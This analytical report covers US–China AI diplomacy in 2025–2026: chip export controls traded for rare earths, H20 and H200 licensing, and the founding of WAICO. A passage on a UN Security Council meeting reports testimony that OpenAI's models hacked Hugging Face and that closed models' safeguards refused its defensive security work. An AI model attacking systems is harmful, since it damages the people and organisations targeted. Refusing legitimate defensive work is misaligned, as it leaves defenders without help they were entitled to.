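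Technology access has produced more results. By February 2026, developers had downloaded Alibaba's open-source Qwen models more than a billion times from the sharing site Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on one of them, and a team in Uganda used another for a model covering 31 Ugandan languages. Unlike seminars, projects like these give smaller countries something they can modify and run themselves.

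Chinese companies also built data centres abroad. Tencent promised more than $150 million for cloud services in Saudi Arabia, and Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai. Both places are wealthy, and the companies expect to earn a return. In Cambodia and Laos, Chinese partners are helping to provide local cloud services and computing infrastructure, which is closer to the plan's promises to the Global South.

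The training programme remained small. The third capacity-building workshop, held in Shanghai in October 2025, had 38 participants from 21 countries.

Yao's list of achievements "since" the plan includes older items, such as the UN resolution of July 2024 and an AI model that China's state power-grid company released in December 2024. The review groups the achievements under multilateral diplomacy, open-source models, capacity building and practical applications. It has no heading for safety, which appears mostly as one topic in regional agreements. None of the projects is a mutual recognition platform, although Yao says elsewhere in the review that the lack of mutual recognition of rules and standards is a continuing problem that raises companies' costs. He accepts that some projects still need to be proven in operation.

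Chinese ministries released further plans in July 2026. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) describes one from the state planning commission and other departments that covers eight areas, including data, computing power, talent, standards and ethics. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) says this plan should help to close the "global intelligence divide". Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes another plan, which again asks countries to sort AI risks into categories and tiers.

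Independent specialists were cautious. In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that China still focuses on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the underlying models. She thinks Beijing's interest is growing as Chinese models approach the strongest American ones, but leaves open whether action will follow. Schaefer sees the popularity of Chinese open-source models as a chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The Atlantic Council's criticism of the American plan is similar. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would put its promises of equality and diversity ahead of its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model partly to avoid relying on Chinese ones.

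### The five questions in July 2025

China asked mainly for capacity building. Its request for technology access was general and addressed to everyone, and the United States could invoke its exception for sensitive goods. The plan made this request weakly, and Li raised access in his speech as a complaint. I find nothing in the plan or the speech that makes safety cooperation conditional on these requests.

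The United States made no concessions in response to the plan. The chip sales it would soon allow resulted from trade talks, where Chinese officials had more leverage than the plan gave them.

The plan produced no safety agreement with another government at the time. China offered proposals that other states could adopt or ignore, and the most practically valuable one, sharing information about threats, had to wait for a separate negotiation with the United States.

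The order of events suggests that China did not make safety cooperation conditional on the United States lifting its export controls. China offered to share safety information three days after Washington had promised to tighten them. PBS reported that Xi Jinping complained at the same conference a year later about American curbs on sharing technology. The two governments had agreed two months earlier to hold a dialogue on AI, and it still opened that September.

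## AI chips in the US–China trade negotiations of 2025

The Biden administration kept its chip controls until it left office, as Sullivan had said in Lima that it would. The Trump administration was bargaining over them within six months of taking office, in tariff talks with China, which controlled the supply of rare earths that American factories urgently needed.

By mid-April 2025 the United States was charging tariffs of 145% on most Chinese goods, and China was charging 125% on American ones. Tariffs that high stop most trade, so raising them further would have changed little. Both governments turned to goods that the other could not easily buy elsewhere: advanced chips and chip design software from the United States, and rare earths from China.

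### Why rare earths gave China leverage

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. They are fairly common in the Earth's crust but thinly spread and mixed together, and separating them takes many rounds of chemical treatment that leave toxic waste. Their most important use is in permanent magnets. Electric cars, wind turbines, fighter jets and guided missiles contain magnets made with neodymium, and manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnets keep working when hot.

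China mines more than half of the world's rare earths, does about nine-tenths of the refining, and makes about nine-tenths of the rare-earth magnets. A country that opens its own mine may still have to send the material to China for processing, and building a separate supply chain takes years.

Beijing had limited rare-earth exports before, but dropped its quotas in 2015 after losing a World Trade Organization case. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Licensing is more flexible than a ban because officials can speed up or slow down the paperwork without announcing a policy change. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May.

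American chip controls work more slowly than Chinese controls on magnet exports. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy new Nvidia chips can still use its old ones and buy Chinese ones, so the controls lead to weaker models or higher costs over years. A car factory that runs out of magnets has to stop production. This gave Beijing more leverage in a short negotiation, even if chips matter more in the long run.

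### The licence requirement on the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 US export rules. The chip does far fewer calculations per second than Nvidia's best products, which kept it under the rules' threshold, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained AI models.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's regulatory filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials had stopped using interconnect bandwidth, the speed of data exchange between chips, as a measure in 2023. According to Nvidia, they brought it back citing the security risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one.

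*Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reported that Nvidia first estimated the cost at $5.5 billion and that its shares fell 6%. The Commerce Department also restricted the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. Nvidia (2025) wrote off $4.5 billion in the quarter to 27 April for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restrictions began, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

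These sums show how much the H20 was worth to Nvidia and how much Chinese companies were then willing to spend on it. Three months later, Beijing was discouraging those companies from buying it.

### The truces in Geneva and London

Negotiators led by Bessent and He Lifeng met in Geneva and announced a 90-day truce on 12 May. The United States would lower its new tariffs to 30% and China would lower its own to 10%. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), China had agreed to eliminate its retaliation, which American officials understood to include the rare-earth licences.

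China continued to approve licences slowly. It had a grievance because, a day after the truce, the US Commerce Department had warned companies that using AI chips made by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could break American export rules. In late May, the US government stopped sales to China of chip-design software, some aircraft engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. Both governments were now making access to their exports conditional on the other's actions.

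American and Chinese negotiators met again in London on 9 and 10 June, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joining the American team. After the meeting, Trump announced that China would supply magnets and rare earths. The United States agreed to withdraw the measures it had taken in May, and in early July it let chip-design software companies resume sales to China.

The H20 did not seem to be part of this exchange. Bessent told Congress in June that the administration was not trading AI chips for rare earths.

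### The July reversal

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license the H20. The next day Lutnick told CNBC that the administration had put the chip into the trade deal together with the magnets. In a separate interview, Bessent said the United States had used the H20 control to bargain in Geneva and London.

Bessent's two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the exchange was worked out only after his June testimony. The officials may also have given a diplomatic explanation for a decision made for other reasons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for the sales. Lutnick gave a commercial reason in the same interview, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China's Commerce Ministry treated the licences as Washington's own initiative and asked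 Washington to lift more restrictions.

Two cabinet members said publicly that they had traded a security control for minerals. In April, the government had justified the control by the risk that chips would be diverted to a Chinese supercomputer, and that risk was no smaller in July.

### Fifteen per cent of the revenue

In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China. He said he had first asked Huang for 20%.

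The plan had legal problems, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law behind the export controls forbids the government to charge for licence applications. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors at the end of August that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. Some Chinese customers had received licences since July, but Nvidia had sold no H20s to China that quarter. It had sold some of its leftover stock elsewhere, adding $180 million to its revenue.

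The payment also made the security case harder to understand, because taking a 15% share of revenue would not reduce any danger the H20 posed in Chinese hands. There was no reason to require a licence if the chip was harmless. Charging for a licence makes sense mainly as trade policy.

### Beijing discourages the purchases

On 31 July, two weeks after the reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September they told the biggest technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had designed for China. The same month, China's antitrust regulator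 announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia while trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid.

Nvidia told investors in August that its H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, Fortune (2025) reported. Actual sales were about $50 million. According to VectorShift, a company that summarises earnings calls, Nvidia said the large orders never came because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

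Beijing's discouragement of chip purchases looks more like industrial policy than a reaction to Lutnick's remark about keeping Chinese developers dependent. Each H20 that a Chinese company bought took a sale from Huawei or a smaller Chinese chipmaker. Offence at the remark would have given Beijing little reason to discourage purchases of a second chip as well. The remark probably still contributed, because it gave Beijing an American argument for refusing the chips.

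### The affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls of October

The truce nearly collapsed in the autumn over a change to the Entity List. A listed company could often avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September the US Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with the affiliates rule, which applied the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. The rule immediately extended the controls to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries that were not named on the list.

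The rule affected companies including Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, whose Chinese owner had been on the Entity List since December 2024. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia the day after the rule appeared, citing failures in how the company was run. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers began to run short of parts again.

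On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls. Foreign companies would need Beijing's permission to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. The United States had long used the same method with chips, claiming authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The Chinese rules also borrowed some American thresholds. Officials would examine applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or for AI research with possible military uses.

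This was the only point in the year's negotiations at which China placed controls on AI itself. Its reason was the technology's military uses, which is also the reason Washington gives for its chip rules. Accidents and the loss of human control were not factors. China also weakened its own argument against "unilateral coercive measures" by copying one.

Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100% from 1 November and controls on exports of critical software.

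### The Busan terms

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in six years. Their negotiators had agreed on the outline of a trade deal in Kuala Lumpur the previous weekend. The White House published its account of the terms on 1 November in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
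| Export controls | Suspends the rare-earth rules of 9 October; issues general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspends the affiliates rule for one year from 10 November |
| Tariffs | Suspends the retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March | Removes 10 percentage points; keeps its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 |
| Companies | Ends its investigations of US companies in the chip supply chain; lets Nexperia's Chinese factories resume trade | No new commitment |
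| Shipping | Withdraws its retaliation and its sanctions on shipping companies | Suspends its measures against Chinese shipping for one year |
| Other | Restricts chemicals used to make fentanyl; buys 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028 | No new commitment |

The United States cut the tariff Trump had imposed over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, from 20% to 10%, according to the law firm alert *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025).

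American officials described the general licences as the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls imposed since 2023, which would include the mineral bans that followed the December 2024 chip rules. But China kept its April licensing system and agreed to issue broader permits under it. The United States likewise suspended the affiliates rule without repealing it. Each government can therefore restore its measures quickly if the other fails to deliver, which made the side payments credible in Kapstein's sense.

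The White House did not mention the H20 or any other AI chip in the terms. Trump told reporters after the meeting that he and Xi had talked about chips, but not about Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time.

### Whether AI safety came up

The published terms cover soybeans, fentanyl, ships and magnets but not AI safety, which is also absent from public accounts of the Geneva, London and Madrid talks. The closest reference is in the Chinese readout of the Busan meeting, where officials listed AI as a promising area for cooperation, alongside illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. They did not say what the cooperation would involve or mention any danger from AI.

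Someone may have raised the subject in private, which a trade fact sheet would not necessarily record, but it had no result in 2025. The two governments had no AI dialogue at the time.

Unlike in the earlier cases, China set a condition. It withheld rare earths until it got some relief from American restrictions and tariffs, including the suspension of the affiliates rule. It asked for nothing on capacity building, which has no obvious place in a bilateral trade negotiation.

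China, however, withheld magnets, which could close American factories. Beijing had little reason to hold back AI safety cooperation as well, since that would have put much less pressure on Washington. This may explain why China complained about chips at Geneva in 2024 and at the UN but never made chip access a condition of cooperation. By refusing to discuss AI risk, China would also have lost its reputation as a responsible power.

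Washington agreed to license the H20 in July 2025 and allowed a stronger chip that December, and the AI dialogue followed in 2026. This order fits the idea that chip relief secures safety talks, but other evidence counts against it. By the officials' own account, the H20 licences were granted in exchange for minerals. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the US trade representative, chip controls did not come up when Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. A better explanation is that the truce made a dialogue politically possible by calming the relationship as a whole.

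### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after meeting Xi in Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 belongs to the Hopper family, one generation behind Blackwell, but it has roughly six times the processing power of the H20 and can train large models as well as run them.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export these chips to China and began considering each one on its merits if the exporter met certain conditions. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, exports to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and sellers had to check that buyers would not use the chips for military purposes.

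The US government's share rose to 25% and became an import tariff. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, and the United States charges the tariff when chips bound for China enter the US. It can do this because the chips have to pass through American laboratories first. Taxing the chips as imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which had made the 15% arrangement legally doubtful.

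By 11 May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, counting both the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) describes the licence records behind these figures, which Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made public in November 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

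### Why few chips reached China

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the number of Nvidia H200 chips shipped to China was still "trivial" despite export approvals, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

Nvidia said that the American review took more than half a year and came with strict conditions and limited volumes. But by then the main obstacle was China's own policy. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing had deliberately kept its companies from buying the H200 as part of its drive for self-sufficiency. In July it began to make exceptions for companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which had to explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. Analysts told Feng that the government wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of computing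 power for training while domestic chipmakers caught up.

The exceptions were small. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips that summer, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Stan puts the American limit at 75,000 per buyer, and the licence records show that it varied. Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland and allowed them to ship chips to Hong Kong, a separate customs territory. But Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

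Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, after telling investors in August to expect none. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why. AsiaOne, which carried Reuters' report, said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

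The last two numbers do not match well. At the reported initial price of around $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the estimate of the stock is too high. In both cases, only a small part of what Washington had approved was in use on the mainland.

Three days after Kress spoke, Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" from China as it tried to build its own chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The licence records suggest this explanation needs correcting, since Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without customers who wanted them. Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than they received, but their government stood in the way.

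### How much chip access is worth as a side payment

Beijing's refusals when Washington offered chips are the best evidence so far of what China would give for access to them. If Beijing had badly wanted the H20 or the H200, it would have let Chinese companies buy them.

Some access would still be valuable to China. The chips Washington offered were a generation or more behind, and they took customers from Huawei. But Chinese chipmakers need high-bandwidth memory and better chipmaking equipment. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted the United States to ease its limits on that memory as part of a trade deal. Concessions on memory and equipment would help China become self-sufficient, but Washington has been least willing to consider them.

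Beijing seems to value protection for Chinese companies more than finished chips. It suspended its strongest rare-earth controls in exchange for the US suspending the affiliates rule, but it did not visibly use its leverage in Busan over the H20, which Chinese regulators were already discouraging.

China may also be limiting purchases of the H200 to press for Blackwell chips. Officials loosened the limits in July 2026, when the shortage became serious. If China was pressing for Blackwell, it had failed by November, when Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence.

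Unpredictable American policy probably further reduced what China would concede for access to the chips. The US government changed its terms for selling Nvidia's H20 three times between April and August 2025, before any had shipped under the new licences. A Chinese company that designs its data centres around American chips has to assume that the next rule may cut off its supply.

This makes the "chips for safety" deal that Singer describes look weaker than it did in 2024. The concession would do American officials serious political harm, and Beijing might decline to use it. A package that includes memory, chipmaking tools or Entity List removals may be different, but granting these would come closer to what the controls exist to prevent.

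### The American argument over bargaining with security controls

Members of both parties in Congress attacked the policy, though for somewhat different reasons. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" and weakened existing safeguards. He noted that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), which reports his remarks, adds that the department had held off listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

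That restraint is also a side payment, perhaps a larger one than the H200, and China could benefit from it without buying anything.

Mast objected to the buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) stressed that the approvals included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies, and said that Nvidia had asked to use possible chip-smuggling fronts to make some of its sales. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

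The critics' more serious objection is that trading away export controls weakens Washington's credibility. Washington told allies such as the Netherlands and Japan that they should give up sales of chipmaking equipment to China because the danger was real. If it sells AI chips to China when it needs magnets, those governments may reasonably ask why their companies should lose sales. Beijing has long called the controls economic suppression under another name, and a control that Washington will lift for a trade concession fits that description fairly well.

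Lutnick answered these criticisms by defending the H20 with a version of Huang's long-standing argument that the controls drive Chinese customers to Chinese chipmakers. Officials also stressed that Blackwell chips remained off limits, and Bessent credited Trump with a "very firm line". A spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the January rule had imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. In August 2025, Kress told investors that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy.

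The argument that selling chips would keep China dependent on US technology has held up worst, because China mostly did not buy them. Beijing pursued self-sufficiency both when Washington refused to sell and when it offered to. The administration therefore lost one of the main benefits it expected from sales, though this does not prove that strict controls would have worked better, since they also encourage Chinese chipmaking.

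A stronger defence is that mineral supply is itself a security interest. American fighter jets and missiles need rare-earth magnets. If a shortage would harm the US military soon, and older AI chips would help China's military only somewhat and later, then trading chips for magnets is a security decision, even though trade officials made it. Critics would have to show that selling China the H20 and H200 does more harm than a magnet shortage would. Meeks and Mast focused on the weakened safeguards and on who received the chips, and neither addressed what the United States would have done without magnets.

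Even if one accepts that defence, Chinese negotiators will enter later talks knowing that Washington will trade some chip controls under enough pressure, and which kind of pressure worked. But the administration has not treated every control as negotiable. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

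## The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's diplomats were turning its offers of help to developing countries into an international organisation while its trade officials bargained with Washington over chips and magnets. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day China published its Action Plan. On 16 July 2026, in the same city, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Unlike China's earlier statements on AI governance, which were non-binding speeches, plans and UN recommendations, the treaty binds the states that ratify it, though it is less clear what it obliges them to do.

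### From proposal to treaty

In July 2025 the organisation had a name and a purpose but no members. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China did not win formal approval for it that year.

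Xi Jinping promoted the proposed organisation on 1 November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea. In June 2026, Chinese officials were stepping up preparations and inviting all countries to join, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). That month the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the organisation as China's response to calls from the Global South to close the digital divide.

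UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day Xi opened the World AI Conference and said AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" and not one country's "solo performance". He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He said China would improve its laws, application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

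A thousand places a year would be a large increase over the workshops China had held for the Group of Friends, its capacity-building group at the UN, which drew nearly 200 representatives in two years. But the new places come to only seven or eight people a year for each of more than 130 developing countries. That could staff a small regulator's AI office within the five years, but it would not create an AI industry.

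China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November 2026. Three days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that 38 countries had become founding members. He described China as still preparing to set up WAICO. Russia's government accepted the treaty later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav (2026).

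### What the treaty covers

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs briefly summarised the treaty on the day of the signing in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The summary describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its members aim to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to develop the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

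The most specific account comes from the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, six of whose members signed. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) gives three objectives: to widen cooperation, increase access to AI technologies and services, and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. It also gives three main functions: to harmonise technical standards, make different AI products work together, and support open-source AI.

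None of these summaries describes WAICO's organs, budget, voting rules or conditions for joining and leaving. The Chinese legislature's ratification decision (2026), as Xinhua released it, is a single sentence without the treaty text.

Those missing rules will largely decide how much control China has. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier, the published rules give China about a quarter of the votes, enough to block major decisions that need a three-quarters majority. Britain, France and Germany could see those terms before they joined. A government considering WAICO needs to know at least who pays for it and whether China can veto its decisions.

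### Access and safety among its functions

WAICO's role in technology access is clearer than its role in safety. Support for open-source AI would help members obtain models, and Chinese companies release many of the most popular open-source ones. Training is also a priority. Guo said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. But the Chinese government, not WAICO, has promised the 5,000 training places, and nobody has announced a training budget for WAICO itself.

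Computing power is the weakest part of the offer. "Access to AI technologies and services" could include cheap cloud computing, but the summaries don't mention chips, data centres or funding. Computing power is the most expensive need for many members, and it would be the hardest for China to meet because China is short of advanced chips itself.

The most promising function for safety is harmonising standards. Agreed test methods would allow the mutual recognition that China proposed in its 2025 Action Plan. However, "standards" also covers file formats and connections between programs, which matter more for selling products than for preventing accidents. The RCC's list omits model testing and the sharing of incident information. China asked governments for both in the Action Plan, so omitting them is a step back unless they appear in the treaty's detailed articles.

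The summaries also do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. WAICO's members have publicly committed to less on catastrophic risk than the Bletchley signatories did in 2023.

### Who signed

*Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, lists all 29 original signatories.

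| Region | Original signatories, 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This brought the total to 37, one fewer than the number Guo gave in November.

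None of these 37 countries belongs to the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies. India is not among them either, although it hosted the February 2026 AI summit and sees itself as a leader of the Global South.

Poor countries in general would gain little from an end to American chip controls, but the WAICO members Russia, Cuba, Myanmar and Iran would gain directly because they are under US arms embargoes and face the same controls as China.

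### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Ten weeks after the signing, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI, in the same week that Xi visited Trump in Washington. The heads of two leading American AI companies told the Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Fortune).

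Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed doing this in stages. Governments would begin with small agreements that all countries could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said OpenAI had slowed its AI development before and would do so again.

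Pakistan's foreign minister agreed that keeping human judgment and control over AI was the top priority. But Pakistan, one of WAICO's founders, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones.

The warning applies more to some of the American requests than to others. A country can report an incident or ban AI-designed pathogens without denying anyone chips. But if governments verify one another's promises by tracking large data centres and their chips, someone will have to keep records of who owns the hardware, and may then want to decide who can buy it. Thorough testing is also expensive. Roytburg points out that a few wealthy companies could meet the proposed requirements most easily, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI sell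 closed models, which customers can use but not download.

Clement Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gave the Council a practical argument for open models. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. His staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China instead. Delangue told the Council that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI.

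His example is good because defending a computer system often involves the same steps as attacking it, such as examining malicious code, and a safeguard may not be able to tell the two apart. But an attacker can run the same open model with no provider to refuse the request, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Amodei's verification would also be harder if dangerous abilities spread through copies that no company controls. Closed companies could solve part of Delangue's problem by giving trusted defenders wider access, but they would still decide whom to trust, which was his larger complaint.

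### An objection that is no longer only China's

China had raised the link between AI safety and technology denial at the UN, including in Fu Cong's remarks to reporters in 2024. Another government raised it in the UN Security Council in September 2026.

Pakistan is a close partner of China, so its support is not strong evidence of a wider movement. It also has reasons independent of China to distrust technology controls that other countries justify on security grounds. It is outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, and the United States has put Pakistani companies on the Entity List over nuclear and missile work.

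Other WAICO members have made related complaints with different targets. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said when the treaty was signed that Russia wants transparent rules for "extraterritorial technologies", probably meaning foreign products that operate in Russia under another country's control. According to Yao, Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has repeatedly criticised the monopoly of big technology companies. Brazil's complaint is about companies, and changing their behaviour would not remove export controls.

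This wider support lets Beijing keep its bilateral talks calm while others criticise the controls. It could also make the link between safety cooperation and technology access harder to undo. If Washington eased chip sales to China in return for a safety commitment, Pakistan and Russia would have no reason to drop their objections, and might want similar terms.

### Risk governance or a market for Chinese technology

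WAICO could bring countries without AI industries into decisions about risk, or it could build a bloc around Chinese technology. Some good evidence supports each possibility.

The inclusion argument for WAICO starts with the fact that 25 of its 29 original signatories had no part in the Bletchley Declaration, the first international statement on frontier AI risk. Only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had endorsed it. People can use AI to attack banks and hospitals in the other 25 countries as easily as anywhere else. In a commentary on the ratification, China's state-run Economic Daily (2026) says WAICO was created because governance is fragmented and developing countries have far too little representation in it.

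Several members are also hard to describe as Chinese clients. Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei have maritime disputes with China, and Brazil and Indonesia buy technology from many countries. They presumably joined expecting to gain something, and membership does not seem to require them to give up American products. Pakistan's speech in New York also offers some support, since it put human control first and the complaint about access second.

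The inclusion argument does not address risk, and WAICO has not announced a testing programme, a way to report incidents or a set of safety standards. It may be too early to expect these while members are still ratifying its treaty, but safety work, unlike training and open-source support, did not have definite advocates from the beginning.

Supporters of the bloc interpretation can point to the organization's functions. A country that adopts common standards and makes its systems compatible with those of other members will find it easier to buy from them, and China has by far the largest AI industry among the members. Malaysia shows how this might work. According to Yao, the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs its AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and open-source models from DeepSeek, and a national laboratory has adapted models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Malaysia calls this arrangement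 sovereign because it runs the systems at home, and open models do give it more control than a foreign subscription would. But it still depends on China for new chips and the next generation of models.

Some members are frank about their commercial hopes. Grigorenko said that taking part would help promote Russian products and skills in foreign markets. He added that Russia is one of the few countries with its own large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. This suggests that Moscow sees itself as a seller alongside China. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes global AI governance as a choice between a Chinese-led path anchored in WAICO and an American-led path centred on export controls. That description fits a rival bloc, but it is a commentator's framing and does not bind the 38 governments.

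On present evidence, the bloc interpretation better explains WAICO's functions, as long as "bloc" means a market and not an alliance. The summaries contain no duty to buy Chinese products or to support China politically. The inclusion interpretation better explains the membership, which includes countries that would gain little from taking sides. Both can be true if China offers membership to countries that want it and expects to sell them technology once they join.

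### The UN's panel and its dialogue

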